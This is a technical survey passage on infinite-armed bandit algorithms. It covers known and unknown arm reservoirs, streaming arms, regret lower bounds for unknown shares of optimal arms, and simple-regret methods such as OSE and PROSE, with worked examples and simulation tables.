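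The rule depends on some arms being almost perfect. Berry and colleagues state a version for success probabilities that are uniform between a and b, with b below 1, but it does not work. With a = 0, b = 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, it requires 71 successes in a row, which practically never occur. It therefore switches after every failure, and 72 per cent of rounds end in failure, compared with the stated bound of about 51 per cent.

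Some rules need no knowledge of the reservoir. Berry and colleagues mention a 1995 rule by Herschkorn, Peköz and Ross that keeps the first arm until it fails once, the second until it fails twice in a row, and so on. Its success rate eventually reaches the best possible value, whatever the reservoir. But after 500 rounds with uniform means, its success rate is 0.79, compared with up to 0.92 for rules designed for that reservoir. Berry and colleagues did not study algorithms that learn the reservoir from the rewards, a problem they called interesting and difficult.

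Chan and Hu, in *Infinite Arms Bandit*, extend the known-reservoir results to other rewards and tail exponents. They assume that rewards cannot exceed 1 and that arms can have means arbitrarily close to 1. With loss defined as 1 minus the reward, their algorithm keeps an arm as long as its mean loss appears to be at most a target ζ.

To find the best target, they consider an easier problem in which the algorithm learns x as soon as the arm produces its first positive loss. Let λ be the average size of that loss, which is 1 for 0–1 rewards, and let p(ζ) be the probability that a new arm meets the target. The regret is then about

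λ/p(ζ) + n·E[x | x ≤ ζ].

It is smallest when

n·E[max(ζ − x, 0)] = λ.

The left-hand side is the expected gain over n rounds from trying one more arm when the current arm has mean loss ζ, and the right-hand side is the loss incurred by trying it. At this target, the regret equals nζ. For uniform means, the equation becomes n·ζ²/2 = 1, so ζ = √(2/n) and the regret is √(2n), the bound of Berry and colleagues.

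In practice, the algorithm has to judge an arm from its rewards. After t pulls with average loss x̄ and standard deviation s, it drops the arm if either x̄/b or x̄ − b·s/√t exceeds ζ, where b is log log n in the simulations. The first condition quickly removes very bad arms, and the second removes slightly bad ones once the evidence is strong enough. With uniform means and n = 10,000 rounds, b is about 2.2 and ζ about 0.014, so the algorithm drops any arm that fails within its first 31 pulls.

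Chan and Hu prove that the ratio of this algorithm's regret to nζ tends to 1 as n grows, and that no algorithm can achieve a smaller limit. The proof assumes some regularity of the rewards. The algorithm does not require their distribution, but it needs the number of rounds, the tail exponent and the constant c to compute the target.

### Computing the target from losses

At the best target, regret is nζ whatever the reservoir, so the target equals the regret per round. This suggested an empirical version to Chan and Hu, in which the total loss so far, divided by n, replaces ζ. In each round, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

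1. For every arm tried so far, compute the larger of x̄/b and x̄ − b·s/√t.
2. If the lowest of these values is no higher than the current target, pull that arm.
3. Otherwise, pull a new arm.

The target starts near zero, which encourages exploration, and rises as losses accumulate. The algorithm stops searching when the loss expected from the best arm over n rounds is about equal to the loss it has already incurred. This is the condition M = n·M^(−1/β) from the balancing argument. The algorithm can check it without knowing β, so it never estimates β.

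Chan and Hu's theorem covers only an idealised version of the algorithm, which learns an arm's mean loss at the first positive loss. It stops at the smallest number of arms M for which the best mean loss is at most Mλ/n. As n grows, its regret approaches a constant multiple of the optimal nζ. The constant is 1.10 for β = 1, 1.24 for β = 3 and 1.36 for β = 5. It never exceeds 2, so not knowing the reservoir at most doubles the regret in this easier problem. The limit holds for each fixed reservoir, so the theorem does not give a number of rounds that is enough for all reservoirs.

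Chan and Hu do not prove a regret bound for the version that relies on noisy averages. If a good arm appears early, this version can search longer than necessary because it cannot distinguish luck from an abundance of good arms. If no good arm appears for a long time, the target rises and the algorithm may accept a poor one. *Pure-Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits with General Arm Reservoirs* reports that, as of 2018, its authors knew of no algorithm that provably adapts to general unknown reservoirs with near-optimal cumulative regret.

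The evidence for the practical version comes from simulations. The table shows average regret over 10,000 runs with 0–1 rewards. The first column gives the distribution of the arms' mean losses.

| Mean losses | β | Rounds | Asymptotic lower bound | Target from the known reservoir | Target from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 1,000 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 54.0 |
| Uniform | 1 | 100,000 | 447 | 504 | 531 |
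| Beta(3, 1) | 3 | 1,000 | 251.5 | 284.2 | 299.6 |
| Beta(3, 1) | 3 | 100,000 | 7,950 | 8,660 | 10,040 |
| Beta(5, 1) | 5 | 1,000 | 426.3 | 474.0 | 509.6 |
| Beta(5, 1) | 5 | 100,000 | 19,790 | 21,220 | 25,470 |

For uniform means, an algorithm that computes the target from data has about 5 per cent more regret than one given the reservoir. At 100,000 rounds, the difference is 16 per cent for β = 3 and 20 per cent for β = 5, which is consistent with the theorem, where the extra regret increases with β.

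An older approach, from *Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits*, draws a fixed number of arms at random and runs a UCB algorithm on them. In Chan and Hu's simulation with uniform means and 100,000 rounds, its regret was 4,432, more than eight times that of the empirical version, even though they used the reservoir to set the number of arms. They note that it has no way to reject weak arms quickly.

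Chan and Hu also tested the empirical version on the time it took to retrieve 760 university home pages, with over 1,300 measurements per page. Each page was an arm and each retrieval time a loss. They shuffled the measurements for each page, which removed any changes over time. Over 130 rounds, the empirical version averaged 212 milliseconds, compared with 203 for POKER, an earlier algorithm for problems with many arms. Over 1,300 rounds, the empirical version averaged 124 and POKER 132. The next best method averaged 276 in the shorter test and 189 in the longer one. Only the shorter test represents a problem in which the algorithm cannot try every arm, because the longer one has more rounds than arms.

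The method is less suitable for problems such as choosing headlines, where even the best headline has a click rate of perhaps 15 per cent. Every arm then has a mean loss of at least 0.85, so the total loss grows at nearly the same rate whichever arms the algorithm pulls. The target therefore mostly measures the number of rounds played rather than the reward lost by searching.

### Arms that appear only once

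In some problems, the algorithm cannot return to an arm it has passed over. *Online Multi-Armed Bandit* (Roy, Thirumalai and Zurier, 2017) gives the example of a platform that offers workers one at a time. The client can give the current worker another task or ask for a new worker, but cannot call back an earlier one, who may be busy elsewhere. There are K arms and n pulls, each with a loss of 0 or 1. If the algorithm reaches the last arm, it must use that arm for all remaining pulls.

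Suppose the arms' mean losses are uniform between 0 and 1 and n is at least K². The rule of Roy and colleagues gives arm i a trial of K − i pulls. The algorithm moves to the next arm if the current one has a second loss during its trial, and otherwise keeps the current arm for good. Trials get shorter as fewer arms remain, which makes them easier to pass. With 100 arms, the first arm has a 2 per cent chance of passing its 99-pull trial, while the fiftieth has about a 4 per cent chance of passing its 50-pull trial.

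Roy and colleagues prove that the rule's expected loss per pull is at most about 6/K, and that no rule can do better than about 2/K. For 100 arms and 10,000 pulls, these bounds are 0.06 and 0.02, and a direct calculation puts the rule's expected loss per pull at about 0.034.

The lower bound comes from an easier problem in which one pull reveals an arm's mean loss. The best policy keeps an arm if its mean loss is below the loss expected from continuing with the rest of the stream. Let b(r) be the expected loss per pull with r arms left and a very large number of pulls. The next arm beats b(r − 1) with probability b(r − 1), and its mean loss is then half of that on average. Therefore,

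b(r) = b(r − 1) − b(r − 1)²/2,

which approaches 2/r. If the algorithm could return to earlier arms, it could eventually use the best of all K, whose expected loss is 1/(K + 1). Losing access to earlier arms therefore doubles the best achievable loss over a very long run.

If n is smaller than K², Roy and colleagues ignore all but √n of the arms, which bounds the loss per pull by 6/√n. Two earlier algorithms do better without ever returning to an arm. The 1997 rule of Berry and colleagues has a bound of 2/√n, and the loss per pull of Chan and Hu's known-reservoir algorithm approaches √(2/n), the lowest possible even when returning is allowed. Losing access to earlier arms therefore matters only when the stream is short enough to run out.

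Roy and colleagues extend their rule to reservoirs in which the probability of a mean loss below x is about C·x^β near zero, with β a whole number. Arm i now has to complete

(β!·C·(K − i + 1)/2)^(1/β)

pulls without any loss. If n is at least of order K^(1+1/β), the loss per pull is of order (C·K)^(−1/β), which is optimal up to a constant factor. The rule needs both β and C.

### Estimating the upper end from first losses

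For an unknown C, Roy and colleagues use the beginning of the stream to estimate it:

1. Pull each of the first K^0.9 arms until its first loss. If T pulls came before the loss, record (β!)^(1/β)/T as a rough estimate of the arm's mean loss.
2. Divide these records into K^0.7 groups of K^0.2, take the smallest record in each group, and average these minimums.
3. Multiply the average by K^(0.2/β)/Γ(1 + 1/β), where Γ is the gamma function. The result estimates C^(−1/β).
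4. Run the rule for a known reservoir on the remaining arms, using this estimate.

A single value of T says little about a particular arm, but the values from many arms reveal the shape of the reservoir near zero. An arm with mean loss x produces T pulls without a loss, followed by a loss, with probability (1 − x)^T·x. Averaging this over a reservoir with P(x ≤ y) = y^β gives about β·β!/T^(β+1) for large T. Summing over all values of at least 1/y then gives

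P(1/T ≤ y) ≈ β!·y^β.

The estimates 1/T thus have the right exponent, but they are small β! times as often as they should be. Multiplying each by (β!)^(1/β) corrects this. The third step uses the fact that the smallest of L draws from the reservoir has a mean of about (L·C)^(−1/β)·Γ(1 + 1/β).

The first stage produces at most one loss for each arm it uses, or K^0.9 in total, while the total loss over all pulls is at least of order K. Its effect on the total is therefore negligible for very long streams. It matters at realistic lengths because the first stage also uses up arms. With 10,000 arms, it uses 3,981, about 40 per cent of the stream. If β = 1, having only the remaining 60 per cent raises the loss per pull by about two-thirds. The first stage uses less than 10 per cent of the arms only in streams of more than ten billion arms.

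Roy and colleagues present this part as a sketch and report no simulations. The procedure doesn't cover the case where an arm's first pull is a loss, which makes T = 0 and the record infinite. With uniform means, this happens half the time. Capping the records at 1 would avoid infinite averages, but the proof would have to account for the cap.

Extrapolation is a more serious difficulty. With 10,000 arms, each group contains only about six. If their mean losses are uniform, the smallest averages about 0.14. The rule uses this value to set its target for a good arm, which is a mean loss of a few ten-thousandths. The estimate is useful only if the reservoir follows the power law from 0.14 down to that target.

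### Conditions on the family of reservoirs

The guarantee therefore requires all candidate reservoirs to be similar near the best end. Let F(x) be the probability that a new arm's mean loss is at most x. Roy and colleagues assume that β is known, that the first β − 1 derivatives of F are zero at x = 0, and that the βth derivative there is between 1/B and B for some fixed B. For β = 1, this bounds the density of arms at the best end from above and below.

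The proof also assumes that this derivative is equicontinuous at zero, meaning that it stays almost constant within the same range near zero for every reservoir in the family. Otherwise, a reservoir's derivative could change closer to zero than the algorithm can observe.

Roy and colleagues argue informally that some such condition is unavoidable. One can construct a sequence of reservoirs, each reaching its limiting behaviour later than the last. However long the stream is, some reservoir in the sequence still behaves completely differently from its limit at the relevant scale, so the loss cannot be small.

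For example, let reservoir j have density 1 for mean losses between 0 and 1/j, no arms between 1/j and 1/2, and all other arms between 1/2 and 1. Every reservoir in this family has density 1 at zero, so B = 1 would satisfy the condition on the derivative. But if j is 1,000 times the number of arms in the stream, the chance that the stream contains an arm with a mean loss below 1/2 is less than 1 in 1,000. Any algorithm will then lose about 1/2 or more per pull.

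The example proves that no algorithm can guarantee a small loss for the whole family. However, someone who knew j would do no better, so the example doesn't prove that having to learn the reservoir increases the loss. Proving that would require comparing an algorithm that has to learn the reservoir with the best algorithm for each known reservoir.

### What the estimate adds

The conditions also limit how much estimating C can help. An algorithm that skips the first stage and always uses the smallest C the family allows will often run trials that are too short and accept worse arms than necessary, but its loss per pull is still of order K^(−1/β). The largest and smallest allowed values of C differ by a factor of B², so the loss is at most about B^(2/β) times the loss with the right C. For β = 1 and B = 2, that is a factor of 4. Estimating C can remove this factor, which is worthwhile if B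 is large.

Estimating β would be more valuable. With 10,000 arms, K^(−1/β) is 0.0001 for β = 1 and 0.01 for β = 2. Roy and colleagues say their method extends to a finite list of candidate exponents, because the estimate of C eventually falls outside the allowed range if the exponent is wrong. They argue this only briefly and do not say how long the stream has to be.

For arms without noise, where one pull reveals an arm's value, *Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits with Unknown Value Distribution* (David and Shimkin, 2014) had already given an algorithm that needs neither β nor a list. It draws new arms and computes the gap between the best value and the value ranked at a position proportional to log n. Once n times this gap is small relative to k, the number of arms drawn so far, it draws another k arms and keeps the best of all. If it cannot return to earlier arms, it instead draws new ones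 until it finds a match for one of the high values found earlier.

The regret of both versions is within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound, even if μ* is unknown. The constants are large, though: for uniform values, the bound for the version that can return to arms is about 40·√n·ln n, which is less than n only when n exceeds about 250,000 rounds. David and Shimkin (2015), in *Refined Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits with Deterministic Rewards*, remove the logarithm for most reservoirs when the algorithm knows an upper bound on how fast values fall off from the top. For uniform values on an interval of length 1, their bound is 4.1·√n + 1. They also show that a logarithmic factor above the general lower bound is unavoidable for a reservoir with very many nearly optimal arms.

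The 2014 algorithm needs its own regularity condition. When the top share of arms doubles from ε to 2ε, the distance from μ* to the lowest value in that share must grow by at least some fixed factor. Every power law satisfies this, but a reservoir with a few superb arms above a large group of equal ones does not. Suppose one arm in a million has a value of 1 and all others have a value of 0.6. After a few hundred arms, the algorithm will almost certainly have sampled only arms with value 0.6, so it stops searching and loses 0.4 in every later round. Over a hundred million rounds this adds up to 40 million, while searching until it found a superb arm would have lost about 400,000.

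## Where adapting to an unknown arm distribution is impossible

In the previous section's last example, David and Shimkin's algorithm missed the rare superb arms because it stopped searching after a few hundred arms of equal value. Any algorithm that does well when good arms are common has to stop searching early, so it risks the same failure. This conflict arises for cumulative regret (regret summed over all rounds) but not for simple regret.

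### The theorem for an unknown share of optimal arms

*Bandits with many optimal arms* (De Heide, Cheshire and colleagues, 2021) studies a reservoir in which a share p of the arms have the best mean and all others are worse by at least Δ. An algorithm that knows p can draw a number of arms proportional to (log n)/p and run a UCB algorithm on them. If it drew only 1/p arms, there would be a chance of about 37 per cent that none was optimal, and regret would then grow in proportion to n. With the larger sample, about log n of the arms are optimal, and only one of them needs a high upper confidence bound at any given time, so the confidence margins can be narrower than usual and need not depend on n. The regret is at most of order (log n)·log(1/Δ)/(pΔ), and no algorithm can guarantee less than order (log n)/(pΔ).

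The theorem concerns algorithms that do not know the share of optimal arms. Suppose such an algorithm has regret at most c·log n/(pΔ) whenever the share is at least p and the gap is at least Δ. If q is sufficiently smaller than p and n is large enough, the algorithm's regret is at least of order Δ·√n on some problem where the share is q. An algorithm that knew q would have regret proportional to log n on that problem.

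The proof compares two reservoirs with 0–1 rewards. In the first, a share p of the arms have mean ½ and the rest have mean ½ − Δ. In the second, a few of the bad arms (a share q of all arms) have mean ½ + Δ instead.

1. On the first reservoir, each pull of a bad arm costs Δ. The algorithm can therefore pull bad arms at most c·log n/(pΔ²) times on average.
2. The arms that would be superb in the second reservoir look like any other bad arm in the first. They receive only a fraction q/(1 − p) of those pulls.
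3. Each of these pulls adds at most 16Δ² to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data from the two reservoirs (for Δ up to ¼). The total is at most 16c·q·log n/(p(1 − p)), which is below ½·log n if q is small enough.
4. Consider two mistakes: spending at least half of the rounds on bad arms in the first reservoir, and spending more than half on arms with mean ½ in the second. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, their probabilities add up to at least ½·e^(−divergence), or 1/(2√n).
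5. The first mistake costs at least nΔ/2, so an algorithm with logarithmic regret makes it with a probability of order log n/n at most. The second mistake must therefore have a probability of order 1/√n. It also costs at least nΔ/2, which gives an expected regret of order Δ·√n.

For example, let p = 0.1, q = 1/10,000, Δ = 0.1 and n = 1 billion, and suppose the algorithm's regret on the first reservoir is log n/(pΔ), or about 2,070. It then pulls bad arms about 20,700 times. About 2.3 of these pulls go to arms that would be superb in the second reservoir, which is too few to tell a mean of 0.6 from one of 0.4. By the same inequality, the algorithm has at least a 41 per cent chance of spending most of its rounds on arms with mean 0.5 in the second reservoir, so its expected regret there is at least 20 million.

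An algorithm that knew q could keep this loss to about 2 million, ignoring constants. An algorithm that always searched as if superb arms had a share of 1 in 10,000 would lose about 2 million on both reservoirs, which is a thousand times more than necessary on the first. A longer run does not resolve the conflict, because the acceptable number of bad pulls grows only with log n.

### An unknown number of optimal arms

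A similar conflict arises when there are K arms, A of which are optimal, and the gap can take any value. An algorithm that is given A can pick about K/A arms at random, times a logarithmic factor to make it likely that at least one is optimal, and ignore the rest. Its worst-case regret is of order √(Kn/A) up to logarithms, which is the best possible unless nearly all arms are optimal.

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms*, prove how much such an algorithm loses if there are only B optimal arms. If it is optimal up to logarithms for A, its worst-case regret for B is at least of order

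√(KAn)/B, compared with the best possible √(Kn/B).

It is therefore worse by a factor of about √(A/B). With K = 10,000, A = 100, B = 1 and n = 100 million, the two expressions are 10 million and 1 million.

The figure of 10 million comes from failing to detect a gap of about 0.1. With 100 optimal arms, the algorithm's regret may be at most √(Kn/A), or 100,000. If the other 9,900 arms are worse by 0.1, the algorithm can pull them a million times in total, or about 100 times each. Suppose instead that one of these arms is 0.1 better than the 100 good ones. With a noise variance of 1, the average of 100 pulls has a standard error of 0.1, so this is roughly the largest gap that the algorithm may fail to detect. Missing the better arm for 100 million rounds results in a regret of 10 million.

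These figures omit constants and logarithms. The theorem requires A/B to exceed a logarithmic factor, and log n is already 18, so it does not guarantee a tenfold loss at this n.

Earlier proofs, including that of de Heide and colleagues, compare two problems that have no optimal arm in common, which is impossible if A + B is greater than K. Ji and colleagues cover this case by studying how an algorithm behaves when all K arms are equally good. An algorithm tuned for nearly K optimal arms can concentrate on a few arms picked at random, because almost every arm is optimal in the problems it is tuned for. It then has at least an even chance of pulling any given group of B arms no more than about n·B²/K² times in total. An algorithm tuned for B optimal arms must pull them about n·B/K times. If B is 1 per cent of K, these totals are 0.01 per cent and 1 per cent of the rounds, ignoring constants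 and logarithms.

Zhu and Nowak (2020), in *On Regret with Multiple Best Arms*, had already proved that no algorithm can be optimal for every number of optimal arms. They also offer a compromise, MOSS++, which works in phases. Each phase is twice as long as the last but draws half as many arms at random. To keep the benefit of the earlier search, the algorithm also adds one artificial arm for each earlier phase. Pulling an artificial arm means pulling one of that phase's arms at random, in proportion to how often the algorithm pulled each one during the phase.

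The user of MOSS++ chooses a number b between ½ and 1, and a larger b makes the algorithm start with more arms. We write K/A as n^h, so a larger h means optimal arms are rarer. The table shows how regret grows as a power of n, ignoring logarithms.

| h | Known number of optimal arms | MOSS++ with b = 0.6 | MOSS++ with b = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
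| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.95 |

Each setting is optimal at only one value of h. A power of 1 means there is no useful guarantee. Zhu and Nowak prove that no other algorithm can match MOSS++ at every h and beat it at some.

### Recommending one arm at the end

Pulls of bad arms do not add to simple regret, so the first step of the proof no longer limits the search. In the example with a billion rounds, an algorithm could use half a billion pulls, instead of 20,700, on new arms.

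De Heide and colleagues give an elimination algorithm that needs neither p nor Δ:

1. Draw a number of arms proportional to n/log n.
2. Divide a fixed part of the budget, proportional to n/log n, equally among the current arms.
3. Keep the half with the highest averages, then add new arms equal to a quarter of the previous number.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one arm remains, and recommend it.

The algorithm adds new arms because early averages rest on very few pulls, and for some reward distributions the first cuts could remove optimal arms more often than bad ones. The new arms keep the share of optimal arms from falling far below p until each arm has enough pulls for a reliable comparison.

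The probability of recommending a suboptimal arm is at most 2·log n·exp(−C·n·p·Δ²/log n). Apart from constants and the logarithms, no algorithm can do better. But C is only about 0.000015, so with p = Δ = 0.1 the bound falls below 1 only after almost six billion rounds.

*Pure-Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits with General Arm Reservoirs* analyses a simpler method that adds no new arms. It pulls every arm once, discards the worse half, doubles the number of pulls for each survivor, and continues until one arm is left. The guarantee holds for any reservoir if arms with higher means are more likely to have high observed averages, as is true of 0–1 rewards and of Gaussian rewards with equal noise variance.

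### Estimating the tail exponent

For reservoirs with a tail exponent β, the best possible simple regret is of order n^(−1/2) if β is below 2 and n^(−1/β) if it is above 2, up to logarithms. Carpentier and Valko (2015), in *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits*, achieve these rates with a UCB algorithm that uses β to decide how many arms to draw. They also show how to estimate β from about √n pulls:

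1. Draw N = n^(1/4) arms and pull each of them N times.
2. Find the highest average, and let p̂ be the share of arms whose averages are within x of it. The distance x is N^(−ε) for a small ε.
3. Estimate β as log p̂/log x.

The formula comes from solving p̂ = x^β for β. With n = 100 million, there are 100 arms with 100 pulls each. If x = 0.2 and four arms have averages within 0.2 of the highest, the estimate of β is log 0.04/log 0.2 = 2.

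The estimate ignores the constant in front of x^β. If the true share were 2x², about eight arms would be within 0.2, and the estimate would be 1.57 instead of 2. This error shrinks only as 1/log N, but that is fast enough because n^(1/log n) is the constant e, so an error of order 1/log n in the exponent changes the simple regret only by a constant factor. Carpentier and Valko add a small margin to the estimate so that the algorithm draws extra arms rather than too few. They need a lower limit on β to set this margin.

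### OSE: an algorithm that does not estimate the reservoir

Pilliat (2025), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits*, avoids estimating β altogether. The algorithm, OSE (Optimistic Scope Exploration), numbers the arms in random order and takes three steps in each round t:

1. Draw U uniformly between 0 and 1, and set the scope Z to t^U, rounded down.
2. Among arms 1 to Z, pull the one with the highest upper confidence bound. An untried arm has an infinite bound, so the algorithm pulls a new arm whenever the scope contains one.
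3. Among all arms tried so far, recommend the one with the highest lower confidence bound, which is its average minus the margin.

The random scope Z divides the rounds about equally between small and large sets of arms. In round 10,000, for example, Z has a one in four chance of being below 10, and the same chance of being between 10 and 100. With a small scope, OSE concentrates its pulls on a few arms, and with a large one it searches for rare good arms. OSE does not need the right scale for the reservoir as an input, because it uses each scale in enough rounds.

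For the guarantee, let λ(η) be the lowest mean among the best share η of arms. Finding an arm from the best share ρ, and distinguishing it from arms ranked around ν, takes about

max{1/ρ, σ²·ν/(ρ·(λ(ρ) − λ(ν))²)}

pulls. The first term is the number of arms the algorithm must try before it is likely to meet a good one. In the second, about ν/ρ competitors exist for each good arm, and it takes about σ² divided by the squared gap to rule out each of them. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, OSE's recommendation is in the best share η in every round t for which some ρ below η keeps this number below t/ψ for all ν ≥ η. For a reservoir with a share p of good arms and a gap of Δ, this happens after about ψ·σ²/(pΔ²) rounds.

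The guarantee requires no knowledge of the reservoir and holds even if no best mean exists. For reservoirs with a tail exponent, it gives the rates of Carpentier and Valko up to logarithms. However, ψ is 2³⁰·log⁴(5t/δ) and the number of pulls in the formula is always at least 1, so with δ = 0.05 the theorem guarantees nothing for about the first 3·10¹⁵ rounds. Pilliat did not try to reduce the logarithmic factor.

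The practical version, PROSE, uses a much smaller constant. It also corrects a weakness of OSE, which keeps playing the first arm in at least a 1/log t fraction of its rounds, however bad that arm is. PROSE ranks the arms by their lower confidence bounds after every round and takes each scope from the top of that ranking. The scopes grow through a fixed sequence of sizes instead of being random.

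Pilliat tested the algorithms on 5,000 arms over 50,000 rounds, with 2,000 trials per setting, a noise variance of 1 and tail exponents of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. From round 10 onward, PROSE had lower simple regret than an ordinary UCB algorithm, an earlier method based on repeated halving, and OSE. The result depended little on the width of the margins. PROSE was only slightly unstable with very narrow margins and still beat the halving method with wide ones. OSE was unstable with very narrow margins and too cautious with wide ones.

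PROSE also did well on cumulative regret. Its regret followed the long-run growth of the UCB algorithm, which is slower than the almost proportional growth with the number of rounds seen for OSE and the halving method. These results do not conflict with the theorem of de Heide and colleagues, because the simulations had ten times as many rounds as arms and no hidden group of much better arms. Pilliat's guarantee covers OSE, not PROSE, and leaves out cumulative regret because of that theorem.

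### What the positive results rely on

Carpentier and Valko note that their estimate of β can also be used in algorithms for cumulative regret. After √n rounds of estimation, the method from *Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits* would still have regret of the same order as with a known β, up to logarithmic factors. This works because they assume that the power law with exponent β holds, up to constant factors, at every distance from the best mean below a fixed limit, so the algorithm can infer how common better arms are from the arms it has seen. The assumption excludes the two reservoirs in the proof, where the share of arms within x of the best does not shrink as x approaches zero. A guarantee for a whole family of reservoirs requires them all to share the same limit, for the same reason that the streaming algorithm of Roy and colleagues needs its family condition.

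Zhu and Nowak show that an algorithm can adapt to the number of optimal arms if it is given the best mean, μ*, to within about 1/√n. In the example, an algorithm given the best mean of 0.6 would keep looking for a better arm after finding one with mean 0.5. Chan and Hu's rule uses similar information, because it assumes that some arms have mean losses near zero.

The theorem concerns a single task. If many tasks share a reservoir, one long search can show whether superb arms exist, and all later tasks benefit. In the example, such a search loses about 2 million, which is about 200 per task when spread over 10,000 tasks, compared with the 2,070 that each task loses anyway. This requires that the tasks really share a reservoir. Someone must also decide how rare an arm can be and still be worth finding, because no finite search can rule out rarer ones.

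The hierarchical algorithms use the hyperprior to make this decision. Suppose it gives the second reservoir probability w. In a single task, not searching loses about 100 million if superb arms exist, so searching is worthwhile on average when w is above about 2 per cent. Below that, not searching minimises Bayes regret, but the algorithm still loses heavily if the second reservoir is the true one.

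**Simple regret.** Algorithms for simple regret can adapt to an unknown arm distribution because only the final recommendation counts toward regret, so bad pulls before it add nothing. They have to use the whole budget well, but they don't have to detect when they have found the best arm. In an application, this requires a test phase in which poor results do no harm.

*Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence* (Aziz, Anderton and colleagues, 2018) also changes the target. The user asks for any arm in the top fraction α, for example the top 1 per cent. Whatever the arm distribution, 369 random arms include at least one of these with a probability of 97.5 per cent, so the algorithm can fix in advance how many arms to draw. Many arms may lie just below the cutoff, so the user also sets a tolerance ε, and the algorithm may return an arm up to ε below it.

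A fixed target of this kind also helps when the reward from every round matters. *Pure-Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits with General Arm Reservoirs* describes earlier work by Chaudhuri and Kalyanakrishnan that measures cumulative regret against a chosen percentile of the reservoir instead of μ*. Their algorithm's regret per round tends to zero for any reservoir. In the example, a user who chose the top 10 per cent would count an arm with mean 0.5 as a success, and the regret would not include the 0.1 per round lost by missing the superb arms.
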